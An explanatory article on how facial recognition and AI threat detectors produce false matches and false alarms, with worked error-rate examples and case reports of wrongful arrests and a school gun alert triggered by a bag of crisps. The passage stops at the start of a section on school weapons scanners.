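# Wrongful identification and profiling by AI surveillance and security systems

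## How face searches and threat detectors work, and how they err

Software that matches faces or looks for weapons sometimes picks out the wrong person or raises a false alarm, and some innocent people have been arrested, jailed or stopped by armed police as a result. Even a low error rate matters because these systems are used so widely. In 2024, police cameras in England and Wales scanned 4.6 million faces, and forces ran more than 250,000 searches with images gathered after an incident, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office.

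Facial recognition is a technique for measuring how alike two faces are. Researchers began work on it in the 1960s, when a person had to mark points such as the corners of the eyes on each photograph before a computer could compare the distances between them. Current systems learn from training data, a large collection of face photos labeled to show which ones are of the same person. Developers run a procedure that adjusts the software until it rates photos of the same person as similar and photos of different people as dissimilar. The software learns only the distinctions that its training data contains. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests this software for developers around the world, and its *FRTE Demographics* lists the under-representation of a group in training data as one possible cause of false matches.

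Threat detection systems are a separate kind of software. They label an object, sound, behaviour or person as dangerous without identifying anyone.

### The steps of a face search

A face search compares an image of an unknown person, called the probe, with every image in a database of known faces, called the gallery. The probe is often a still from a security camera, and the gallery may contain booking or driving-licence photos. The UK's Police National Database holds over 16.5 million facial records.

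The software first has to find the face in the probe image. Sometimes it fails, or picks a small face in the background. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the Cognitec software that searches the Police National Database. The first results for 28 probe images were odd, so the testers used a manual tool to mark the eyes.

Next, the software turns the face into a list of numbers called an embedding (police documents usually say "template"). Two photos of the same person should produce similar lists, though the individual numbers need not stand for anything a person could name, such as the width of the nose. The software compares the probe image's embedding with that of each gallery image, gives each pair a similarity score, and sorts the gallery by score.

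The results of a face search depend on the system's settings. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* describes one mode that returns a fixed number of top-ranked images, whatever their scores, and another that returns only images scoring above a threshold. Either way, the result is a candidate list, which in police work a person then reviews. In Britain, according to the Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a trained operator decides whether any candidate matches, and an investigating officer makes further checks. Until those checks are done, a match is at most an investigative lead, which justifies further enquiry but does not by itself justify an arrest.

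In the first mode, sorting always puts some image at the top. If the culprit is not in the gallery, the system still returns a list of the usual length, and every face on it belongs to somebody else. A bigger gallery does not help in this situation, because it holds more strangers and the top-ranked one is likely to look more like the culprit. The reviewer then has to judge faces that the software selected for their resemblance to the person in the picture.

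Some impressive test results cover only searches for people whose photo was in the gallery. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested the NEC software of the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police, which apply no threshold when they search images after an event. The correct image came first in every search. In the Cognitec test, it came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. Most of the probe images were of good quality. Neither result covers searches where the culprit's photo is not in the gallery, when an innocent person is certain to head the list.

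### What a similarity score means

An officer's notes in the case of Robert Dillon, a Florida man who is suing over his arrest, recorded a "93% match", according to Law Commentary's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Linked to Facial Recognition Search*. NIST warns that similarity scores cannot be read as probabilities of a match, though a reader could easily take this one to mean a 93 percent chance that the two photos show the same man. Developers choose their own scales, such as 0 to 1, 0 to 100 or 300 to 10,000, and the meaning of a given value can change with a new version of the same product.

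The chance that a match is correct depends on facts outside the two photos, such as how likely the culprit was to be in the gallery, so putting every product on one scale would not solve the problem. In the Cognitec test, at a threshold of 0.70, 99.8 percent of searches for people in the gallery returned the right person, but 32.6 percent of searches for people who were not in it also returned somebody. Suppose that police run 1,000 such searches and that half of the culprits are in the gallery. About 499 searches return the right person and 163 return only strangers, so a search that returns anyone has a 75 percent chance of including the culprit. If only one culprit in ten is in the gallery, the same software at the same threshold returns the right person in about 100 searches and only strangers in about 293, and the chance drops to 25 percent.

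### One-to-one checks, retrospective searches and live scanning

A one-to-one check compares a face with a single stored image, as when a phone unlocks or a passport gate compares a traveller with the passport photo. The person is usually who they claim to be, so the typical error is a wrongful rejection. This is a minor inconvenience. At a passport gate, for example, the gate stays shut and an official has to check the passport.

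Retrospective facial recognition compares an image with a gallery of stored faces after an event. The National Physical Laboratory points out that the person most exposed to a false match is someone in the gallery, who may have been nowhere near the crime. A related use, which British police call operator-initiated, starts with an officer photographing someone who cannot or will not give a name.

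Live facial recognition scans people as they pass a camera and compares their faces with a watchlist, a short gallery of wanted or barred people. It needs a minimum similarity score for a match, since without one every passer-by would set off an alert. A false match mainly harms the passer-by, whom an officer or guard may stop within seconds. Nearly everyone who walks past is not on the list, so almost every scan could produce a false match but not a true one. Accuracy at a passport gate is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on a shopping street.

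### Error rates and the threshold

A false positive is a match between two different people, or an alarm about a threat that is not there. A false negative is a true match or a real threat that the system misses. For face recognition, testers measure false positives in two ways:

- The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold. Testers take many pairs of photos of different people, preferably of similar age, sex and ethnicity, and count the pairs that pass.
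- The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are not in the gallery that still return a match. One wrong candidate above the threshold is enough for a search to count.

The corresponding measure for false negatives is the share of searches for people who are in the gallery that fail to return them.

Raising the match threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones. The National Physical Laboratory used photos of 401 volunteers and a gallery of about 180,000 images to run about 3,500 searches for people in the gallery and 3,900 for people outside it.

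| Threshold | Right person returned | Right person missed | FPIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 32.6% |

The trade-off gets worse towards the bottom of the table. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 finds another 5.5 percent of the people in the gallery with almost no increase in false matches. Lowering it from 0.75 to 0.70 finds only another 0.3 percent, and the share of searches for people not in the gallery that produce a false match rises from about one in eight to one in three. No threshold is correct in itself, and the Home Office guide leaves the balance to the police, who must take account of their duty to treat people equally because error rates at a given threshold can differ between groups. These figures are also for clear photos. Image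 quality affects scores, so a threshold that works on portraits may need adjusting for camera stills.

The two errors have partly different causes. False negatives come largely from problems with the picture, such as poor light, an awkward angle or a face that has aged since the gallery photo. On the most crowded day of the street trials that Mansfield analysed, the system recognised people taller than 170 cm on 91 percent of their walks past the camera but shorter people on only 77 percent, probably because others in the crowd hid them. According to NIST, false positives arise mainly because two people's faces are alike, and they occur even in pristine images. The Cognitec software gave a pair of identical twins scores in the range normal for two photos of one person. Better cameras should therefore reduce false negatives more reliably than false positives.

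### The effect of gallery size

A very low false match rate can still produce frequent false matches, because each search involves so many comparisons. If a comparison between two different people has a probability FMR of scoring above the threshold, it has a probability 1 − FMR of staying below. For a search to come back empty, all N images in the gallery must stay below. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of that is (1 − FMR) multiplied by itself N times, and so:

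FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

For a gallery of 1,000,000 images and an FMR of 1 in 10 million, the formula gives an FPIR of about 9.5 percent, so nearly one in ten searches for an absent person returns a false match. With an FMR of 1 in a million, the FPIR is about 63 percent. When the FPIR is small, it is close to N times FMR, so doubling the gallery roughly doubles the false positives. Operators can offset this by raising the threshold, but this causes more misses.

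The formula does not fit every product. NIST notes that some developers adjust each score based on the other scores in the gallery, and that others build an index to avoid comparing the probe image with every entry. With some of these algorithms, the FPIR stays roughly flat as the gallery grows. Only a direct test of the search system can establish its FPIR.

British authorities often cite a rate of one false alert per 6,000 passers-by, which is based on the same reasoning. Mansfield replayed street footage against a list of 178,000 images, far longer than any real watchlist, and counted 12 false alerts in about 4,000 walks past the camera. Dividing that rate by 17.8 gave the estimate for a watchlist of 10,000. The extrapolation is reasonable, but it rests on 12 false alerts involving only seven people.

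### Why rare targets produce false alarms

The share of alarms that are false depends on how many of the people scanned are on the watchlist. In a hypothetical example, 100,000 people pass a camera and 20 of them are on the watchlist. The system detects 90 percent of those 20 and gives one false alarm per 6,000 other faces. It therefore gives 18 correct alarms and about 17 false ones, so nearly half of its alarms are false.

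- True alarms: 90 percent of 20, or 18.
- False alarms: 99,980 divided by 6,000, or about 17.

Almost half of the alarms are false, although the system wrongly flags only one passer-by in 6,000. If the same crowd included 200 people on the watchlist, the system would raise 180 true alarms and still about 17 false ones.

The rates in the example are close to measured ones. Mansfield found that the NEC software detected 89 percent of listed people. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports the same detection rate for another product, with an estimated one false alert per 5,700 people when the watchlist held 18,000. It also cites College of Policing guidance that the false alert rate should be below 1 in 1,000 in most operations. A system that barely met that standard would produce about 100 false alarms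 and 18 true ones in the example.

Actual deployments can do much better than this. POST reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live system in 2024–25 were true. It gives a false positive rate of 0.0003 percent, or about one false alert per 330,000 faces, far below the rate in Mansfield's test. Together, these figures imply about one true alert per 1,600 faces, compared with one per 5,600 in the example. Shorter watchlists could explain part of the low false alert rate, since Mansfield estimated a rate of 1 in 60,000 for a list of 1,000 images.

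### How threat detection systems learn

Developers train a threat detection system on labelled examples. For a gun detector, they collect images with and without guns, and people mark each gun, usually by drawing a box around it. A training procedure runs the images through the model, compares the output with the labels and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the disagreement, many thousands of times. Detectors for gunshots or fights learn the same way from sound recordings or video. The finished model gives a confidence score for each label, and a score above a threshold again triggers an alarm. The model has learned which patterns of shape, movement or sound went with each label. It has no separate knowledge of what makes an object dangerous, so a harmless object with an outline like a gun's can score highly, especially if the training data included few such objects.

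Real threats are also far rarer than wanted people in a city crowd. Suppose a school's detector checks 10,000 views of people a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000. Staff would get one false alarm every school day, or roughly 1,800 in ten years. If someone brings a gun to the school once in those ten years and the detector catches it, about one alarm in 1,800 is real.

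## Case reports of wrongful arrests after face searches

Police in the United States have arrested at least 16 people who had nothing to do with the crime after a face search pointed to them. England has had at least one similar case. The fullest accounts come from lawsuits, where the arrested person's lawyers could draw on police records and sworn testimony. These accounts give one side of the story, and several of the police forces have declined to comment.

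### Robert Williams, Detroit

In October 2018, a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. He was inside for two minutes and never looked straight at a camera. Robert Williams's arrest for this theft was the first wrongful arrest after a face search to become public.

*Expert Witness Report* (King, 2023), by a face recognition researcher working for Williams's lawyers, reconstructs the search from records and testimony. In March 2019, Detroit police sent three stills to the Michigan State Police, where an employee chose one and cropped it. The state's system used two search engines from different developers to compare this probe image with a gallery of about 49 million images, including current and expired driving-licence photos. Each engine returned either 243 candidates or none, and in this case both returned 243. A separate FBI system, which returns 50 candidates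 or none, returned none.

An expired licence photo of Williams was ninth on one engine's list. His newer licence photo was in the same gallery but did not appear, and the other engine returned no photo of him. This was a reason to doubt the match, since a search that found the right man might be expected to return his newer photo too. The state police analyst rated the quality of the probe image as "poor" and noted that the hairline, ears, eyebrows, jaw and several other features were not visible, but still chose the ninth image. A supervisor approved the choice four minutes after receiving it.

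The report that went back to Detroit had a prominent warning that it was an investigative lead only and not probable cause, the level of evidence that US law requires for an arrest. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation that represented Williams, describes what followed in its *First Amended Complaint* (2023). A salesperson had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but the store did not want to make its staff appear in court. The detective instead arranged for a security contractor, who had only watched the video, to view a photo lineup, in which one photo shows the suspect and the rest show people known to be innocent. She already knew that a face search had produced a match, and held a still from the video as she looked at the six photos. She picked Williams. Her choice added very little to the search result, because she was judging the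 same blurred face.

The detective wrote his warrant request that day. He did not mention that the contractor had never seen the thief in person, or that police had connected the thief to a car licence plate with no link to Williams.

Officers arrested Williams in his driveway on 9 January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters. The next day, investigators showed him the still. He held it up to his face, and they realised he was not the man in it but said they had no authority to release him. He spent about 30 hours in custody before leaving on bond, and prosecutors dismissed the charges two weeks after the arrest. Nobody had checked where he was at the time of the theft. According to his lawyers, he was driving home from work outside Detroit. The city later agreed to pay him $300,000 (Insurance Journal, 2024).

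### Porcha Woodruff, Detroit

In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking. She was eight months pregnant, and according to the ACLU of Michigan, officers arrested her in front of her children.

In Woodruff's case, the witness was the victim, who had met the culprit. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) describe the photos involved in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*. Police searched with an image from surveillance video, and the system returned an old booking photo of Woodruff. Instead of that photo, police put an older driving-licence photo in the lineup, although a recent one was available. The victim selected the older licence photo.

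An eyewitness's identification is not fully independent of a face search, even if the eyewitness sees a different photo from the one the search returned. Both photos showed Woodruff, whom the software had picked for her likeness to the person in the video, so she was likely to resemble the culprit in either. The photo the victim saw was also old and did not show how Woodruff looked at the time of the crime. The victim's description of the culprit did not mention a pregnancy, which would have been hard to miss at eight months. The charges were dismissed.

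### Robert Dillon, Florida

In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave with him. Robert Dillon, a self-employed crab fisherman, lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. The face search in this case produced the "93% match" discussed above, and the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) gives Dillon's account of how police used it.

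Dillon's lawyers believe the probe image was a phone photo of a computer screen showing the restaurant's security video, with the man's face turned and partly in shadow. The investigating officer sent pictures to other police forces. On 15 December, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied with Dillon's name. As far as the lawyers know, the sergeant did not say how many other candidates the search had returned or how they had scored.

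The officer phoned Dillon that afternoon. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. In January 2024, police showed six photos to the restaurant manager, who picked Dillon's and wrote that she was "100%" sure. She had been busy during the incident and had not seen or heard all of it, but she recognised the man as a regular customer. Two days later, a check of licence-plate cameras found no trace of Dillon's two vehicles in the county from the day before the crime to the day after.

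A man who lived 300 miles away was unlikely to be a regular customer. Footage of earlier visits might have given police a better picture of the suspect, and the restaurant's order records might have given them a name. The lawyers believe nobody asked for either. The case file has no entries for the next six months. The officer then applied for a warrant, citing the 93 percent figure and the manager's choice. He left out the phone call, the licence-plate check and the fact that Dillon lived in Fort Myers.

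A deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August 2024. He spent the night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October. He had sent them text messages indicating a normal day at work, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. Clearing the arrest from his record took almost another year.

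Dillon sued in June 2026. Jacksonville Beach police said the decision on a warrant was up to the State Attorney's Office. In ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026), the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs Florida's statewide face search system, said results are "never 'matches'" and the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to treat one as grounds for arrest. The original suit named the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant, but the amended version does not.

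### Angela Lipps, Tennessee and North Dakota

In April and May 2025, a woman with a fake US Army identity card withdrew tens of thousands of dollars in a series of bank frauds. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, investigated, and a face search led detectives to Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother who lived in Tennessee and had never been to North Dakota. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) describes her lawsuit, in which she alleges that the match came from the photo on the fake card, not from the bank's cameras, and that police in West Fargo had considered the result insufficient for charges.

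If that is right, the problem was not a blurred camera image. But the photo on a fake card may not show the person carrying it, so even a correct match could have identified the wrong woman.

US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting four young children. She faced eight felony charges. Her lawyer eventually produced bank records showing that she was more than 1,200 miles away in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. She left jail in Fargo on Christmas Eve with four cents and no winter coat. She could not pay her bills while in jail, and had lost her home, car and dog.

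Accounts of her time in custody vary, partly because she was held in two states. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota. She was arrested in July and released on 24 December, so she was in custody for between 146 and 176 days, slightly less than the "six months" reported in headlines.

Lipps sued the city and a detective for $10 million in September 2026. She claims the detective knew where she lived and knew that she did not fit the description of the woman on video. The police deny wrongdoing, according to *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face recognition software.

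### Kimberlee Williams, Oklahoma and Maryland

A bank investigator, not the police, began the search that led to Kimberlee Williams. Yu and Wessler, two ACLU lawyers, write that a woman posed as account holders at bank branches in three Maryland counties in December 2019 and January 2020. The investigator sent her picture to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators across the country. Someone on the list ran it through facial recognition software and replied with the name and photo of Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland.

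The bank investigator told police in the first county that the name had come from facial recognition, but did not say who had run the search or how. Police in the other two counties heard only that someone had "recognized" the woman as a suspect in the first county's case. Detectives compared the photos and thought the two women looked alike. They did not check whether Williams had been in Maryland, though her social media posts placed her in Oklahoma. They also did not investigate the name on a fraudulent cheque.

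Guards at a military base found the warrants during an identity check in June 2021, while Williams was helping her daughter with a food delivery. She spent six months in jails in Oklahoma and Maryland. After the last charges were dropped, she left jail in mid-December with no phone or money, halfway across the country from home.

### Alvi Choudhury, England

Thames Valley Police were looking for a burglar in Milton Keynes when a face search linked a security camera still to Alvi Choudhury's photo in the Police National Database. Choudhury lived in Southampton, more than 100 miles away. His solicitor, Gould, writes in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that Choudhury had no convictions. The photo, taken more than four years before the burglary, was in the database only because of an earlier wrongful arrest.

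Hampshire Police arrested Choudhury at Thames Valley's request, and he spent almost ten hours in custody. The officers who came to interview him quickly agreed that he was not the man in the picture. His case became public in February 2026, and he is bringing a civil claim against the police.

Choudhury's first wrongful arrest put his photo in the gallery, which exposed him to the second. Dillon's lawyers believe his photos are also still in the database that produced the false match. An innocent person who resembles one suspect stays in the gallery for later searches and has no obvious way to be removed.

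### Other known cases in the United States

The table shows eight further cases. The details come mainly from Yu and Wessler and the ACLU complaint for Dillon. *AI facial recognition tech leads to wave of lawsuits from Black plaintiffs* (Thanawala, 2023) describes Reid's arrest.

| Person | Arrest | Became public | How police confirmed the search result | Custody, outcome and contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
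| Nijeer Parks | Woodbridge, New Jersey, February 2019 | December 2020 | An officer's visual comparison | Ten days in jail; he was miles from the crime and had an alibi |
| Michael Oliver | Detroit, July 2019 | July 2020 | Photo lineup | Three days in custody; prosecution lasted weeks; tattoos covered his arms, unlike the suspect's |
| Christopher Gatlin | St. Louis, August 2021 | January 2025 | Photo lineup | – |
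| Alonzo Sawyer | Maryland, March 2022 | February 2023 | An officer's visual identification | – |
| Randal Quran Reid | Georgia, on a Louisiana warrant, November 2022 | January 2023 | A detective compared video stills with a licence photo | Six days in jail; sheriff's office had the warrant withdrawn; the man on video was much heavier and had no mole |
| Trevis Williams | New York, April 2025 | August 2025 | Photo lineup | He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect |
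| Beau Burgess | Orlando, Florida, August 2025 | February 2026 | Photo lineup | – |
| Jalil Richardson | Charlotte, North Carolina, for police in Jacksonville, Florida | June 2026 | Photo lineup | Nearly three months in jail; prosecutors dropped all charges in May 2026 |

Yu and Wessler also list the arrests of Jason Killinger in Reno, Nevada, in September 2023 and Javier Lorenzano-Nunez in Phoenix in October 2024.

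The arrests harmed these people beyond the time they spent in jail. Richardson lost his job, his home and custody of his children, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest*, which describes his case without naming him. Reid's release depended on his family hiring a Louisiana lawyer, who took photos and videos of him to the sheriff's office. Reid told Thanawala that he still wonders what would have happened without the money for a lawyer.

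### What the cases have in common

Poor probe images are well documented in some cases. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) cites forensic guidance that face recognition software typically works better with 64 to 128 pixels between the centres of the eyes. It also cites police guidelines under which a trained person should judge whether an image is fit to search. In Robert Williams's case, somebody rated the image as poor but still sent out a name.

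Lineups built around the search result are more common. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests in which a witness picked the innocent person from a lineup. The ACLU complaint for Dillon reports the same in more than half of 15 wrongful arrests, and Argueta and colleagues name nine people. The counts differ partly because Richardson's case became public after Yu and Wessler wrote, and because the nine include Sawyer, whom the complaint describes as identified by an officer. Without Sawyer, there are eight. The search had picked someone who looked like the culprit, usually more so than the others in the lineup, so a witness was likely to choose that person even if they were innocent.

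Police also failed to examine strong evidence that contradicted the matches. In Parks's case, they did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else. Reid, Dillon, Lipps and Kimberlee Williams all lived in other states or hundreds of miles from the crime, and police seem not to have checked whether they could have been there. Officers realised their mistake soon after meeting Robert Williams and Choudhury in an interview room, so a careful look at either man before the arrest might have revealed it.

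The ACLU of Maryland points out that in most of the known cases, police arrested people despite having received an official warning that a search result is not enough for an arrest. In Dillon's case, the policy in Jacksonville Beach required the force to make its "own identity determination", but gave no guidance on how to do so. An officer could reasonably think that a lineup met the requirement, even though the lineup depended on the search.

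Judges often lacked the information to catch the error. According to Reid's lawsuit, the detective attributed the identification to a "credible source" and did not mention facial recognition. Maryland police also did not disclose the search that led to Kimberlee Williams.

Commentators disagree somewhat about how much to blame the software. Merino and colleagues argue that people who treat face recognition as the single point of failure misunderstand how police are supposed to use it, which is to support an ordinary investigation. Yu and Wessler argue that the software corrupts the investigation because it finds innocent lookalikes, whom witnesses and officers then mistake for the right person. Both explanations fit the cases. A crab fisherman in Fort Myers would hardly have become a suspect in Jacksonville Beach without a face search, and routine checks would probably have cleared him afterwards.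 A rule that only tells officers to investigate further is unlikely to be enough if they can count a lineup as further investigation.

### Why counts of known cases differ

In March 2025, Merino and colleagues reported at least seven known wrongful arrests in the United States. Yu and Wessler counted 14 in April 2026, and the ACLU gave a count of 15 in its July 2026 complaint. The additional case is Richardson's. Biometric Update described Dillon as the fifteenth person, but Yu and Wessler had already included him in their 14.

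Neither ACLU list names Alain Vizcay Osorio. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested him for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next year after he showed he had not been at the bank, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Including him brings the total to at least 16.

The count has risen partly because older cases have become public. At least 12 of the 16 arrests had already happened by March 2025, when the published figure was seven. Kimberlee Williams's arrest took almost five years to become public, and Gatlin's took more than three. The number of known arrests from 2025 and 2026 will therefore probably grow, and the dates of the known cases are not a reliable guide to whether police are making this error more or less often.

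Robert Williams's case was the first to become public, but police had arrested Parks and Oliver earlier, in 2019. Criminal Legal News quotes Clare Garvie, a lawyer at Georgetown University, as saying of Williams's case that she strongly suspected there had been others.

The counts also depend on which cases qualify. Willie Allen Lynch is not among the 15. Jacksonville detectives arrested him over a $50 drug sale in 2015 after a face search with a poor photo. He maintained that the match was false but could not get the records he needed to challenge it. The US lists also leave out Choudhury, because he was arrested in England, and people whom police stopped but did not arrest, such as Shaun Thompson in London.

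### The race of the people arrested

Most of the people in the known US cases are Black, according to Yu and Wessler. They include Robert Williams, Woodruff, Reid and Oliver, whom the ACLU of Michigan describes as a 25-year-old Black man. By September 2023, at least five Black people had sued over such arrests. Three of the suits were against Detroit police, according to Thanawala.

Kimberlee Williams and Dillon are white. Choudhury is of Asian appearance and told the Guardian that he assumed the officer had seen "a brown person with curly hair" and decided to arrest him.

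Software that makes more false matches for one group can still make them for every other group, so more cases like Dillon's would be poor evidence against the argument that the technology is biased, although Biometric Update suggests they could weaken it. The large share of Black people among those arrested does not prove that the software is biased either, because it also depends on which images police choose to search, whose photos are in the gallery, and which police forces use the technology most. Detroit is a majority-Black city, so several wrongful arrests there would probably include Black residents even if the software made errors at the same rate for everyone.

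### The limits of case reports

Nobody can calculate an error rate from case reports, because the total number of searches by US police is unknown and the count of wrongful arrests is incomplete. Sixteen wrongful arrests would be a rate of one in 62,500 if police had run a million searches, but one in 625 if they had run 10,000. The cases also do not show whether face searches lead to more wrongful arrests than other ways of finding a suspect, such as a tip from the public.

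Many cases come to light only because somebody sues or talks to a reporter, so the known cases are skewed towards people who can prove their innocence and find a lawyer. Someone who lives near the crime scene and was home alone at the time may have no way to show that the match was false, and may plead guilty to a lesser charge. Defendants may also never learn that a face search was involved, as the Reid and Kimberlee Williams cases suggest.

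This selection affects the patterns in the known cases as well as their number. People who live hundreds of miles from the crime can more easily prove that a match is false, so people from out of state may be over-represented. Unchecked alibis are common among the known cases partly because police who confirm an alibi usually don't make the arrest, so there is no case to report. The known cases show that checks can fail badly, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

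A single case also cannot show that unrepresentative training data caused the error. In the Robert Williams suit, the ACLU argued that developers train most of these systems mainly on white faces. It also argued that software from the company whose engine returned his photo had misidentified Black people more often in NIST's tests. That may have made a false match more likely. But the engine would return either 243 candidates or none, the image was poor, and an analyst selected the ninth candidate. The other engine did not return Williams, but it returned 243 other images, and an analyst could have chosen an innocent person from those too.

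Gould makes a similar argument about Choudhury. Tests of the British database's software found higher false positive rates for groups that include Choudhury. A higher rate for a group makes an error more likely for each of its members, but nobody can tell from that rate which errors would have happened anyway. To isolate the effect of training data, researchers would have to run many searches with versions of the software that differed only in the faces used to train them.

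## Case reports of false alarms and profiling by other security systems

Gun-detecting cameras, gunshot sensors, number-plate readers, shop watchlists and police risk scores have sent police or guards to innocent people, as face searches have.

The errors have different causes. The software may give a wrong output, such as labelling a bag of crisps as a gun. It may also have learned from biased labels. If the people who labelled the training data thought that innocent people of a certain appearance looked suspicious, the software will reproduce their judgement. In other cases, the output may be correct but somebody misuses it. More representative training data might prevent some wrong outputs, but it would not remove the prejudice from a label or stop an officer from acting on an alert that a colleague has already cancelled.

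### The gun alert at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, four students were waiting for a lift home from football practice outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, was eating Doritos. At 7:04 pm, Omnilert Gun Detect, the software that checks the county schools' security cameras for visible firearms, raised an alert. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that, according to a lawsuit the students filed in November 2026, the software put the probability of a gun at 90 percent.

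Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that the blue bag alone had not triggered the alert. In the passages quoted by The Baltimore Banner, the Inspector General attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an "unidentified item that extended slightly beyond the fingers" near his hip. Omnilert's spokesman put more weight on the bag, citing the lighting, its colours and the way Allen held it.

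Omnilert's monitoring staff reviewed the alert first, thought the object resembled a gun and forwarded the image within seconds. Two school safety officials and a police representative then examined it and cancelled the alert by 7:06 pm, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

The school's principal had also received the alert, for information only. She opened a link in a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image, but missed the cancellation. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook it. At 7:17 pm she contacted the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23 pm in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, although the original alert was about an object and had been cancelled.

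*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) recounts the students' complaint. According to the complaint, eight officers then ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. They ordered all four to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them. When they found no weapon, one officer said, "It's the Omnilert." If that is accurate, at least one officer knew or guessed that an automated alert had prompted the call, and could have asked whether it was still active. Ten people in the police department had received the original notification.

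Omnilert and the school system both said the technology had worked as intended. This is true only in that the software is supposed to pass doubtful images to people, and the school's reviewers caught the mistake. Omnilert's own reviewers missed it. The company's spokesman told The Baltimore Banner that the object still looked like a gun to most people. Allen, who saw the image when police showed it to him, said it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert has not released the image, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders cannot check either description. The school's reviewers ruled out a weapon in two minutes, which suggests that a careful look was enough.

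The school system changed its account of its rules. A spokeswoman first said that the principal had followed protocol, and later that administrators were expected to deal directly with the central security office. The school system produced no attendance logs, so the inspector general could not confirm that staff had received the training it described. The school system has since retrained administrators and police and accepted the report's recommendations, which include having everyone view alerts in the same app. The students want a court to bar the county from using the software until it has adequate procedures for verifying and cancelling alerts. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them, says in *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026) that officials already knew the software regularly produced false alerts.

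#### How often the alerts were wrong

The lawsuit alleges that more than 99 percent of Omnilert's alerts in the county were false positives. The inspector general reported that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 percent of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1 percent of the alerts that reached the schools between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to police. If both of the inspector general's figures come from the same stream of alerts, fewer than one in 2,500 flagged objects required a call to police.

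Matthews points out that not all of the other alerts were errors, since some showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. A camera that flags a realistic toy gun is working correctly, even though nobody is in danger. The figures still show that a 90 percent score means little on its own. Guns are so rare in schools that most alerts will be harmless even if the software is good, and staff who see thousands of them may stop looking carefully or, like the principal, treat one as real after others have dismissed it.

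The number of people who receive an alert also matters. In Charles County, also in Maryland, Omnilert alerts go only to the security team. Its director, Jason Stoddard, said the district had had no false positives, but he also described contacting the parents of children who had been playing with toy weapons, so he may have meant that no alert had led to an unnecessary police response. Baltimore County had another false alarm within weeks. WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports that police searched Parkville High School after an Omnilert alert and found no weapon.

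Making the software less sensitive would risk missing more real guns. In January 2025, a student with a handgun killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante at Antioch High School in Nashville. The school was running Omnilert, which gave no warning before the shooting began. The company said the gunman was too far from the cameras. A survivor sued Omnilert and the installer in May 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*.

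#### The question of race

All four boys at Kenwood are Black. The inspector general concluded that the software "did not show any bias", on the grounds that it looks only at objects and does not consider race or gender. But a detector with no setting for race can still make more errors for one group, for example if dark objects in dark-skinned hands are harder to make out in evening footage. It is unknown whether Omnilert does this, because no public test compares its false alarms for Black and white students, and a single case is not enough to tell.

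Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, asked whether the principal would have alerted anyone if the students had been white. That question is about staff decisions rather than training data, and answering it would require records of which cancelled or doubtful alerts staff passed on and who appeared in each image.

### Weapons scanners at school doors

Walk-through scanners usually cause less harm when they are wrong, because a guard just looks in a bag. But their error rates can be far worse than the sales material suggests. Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, has its Express scanners in more than 800 schools in 40 states. Ferguson (2024) explains in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the scanners use low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of concealed objects.

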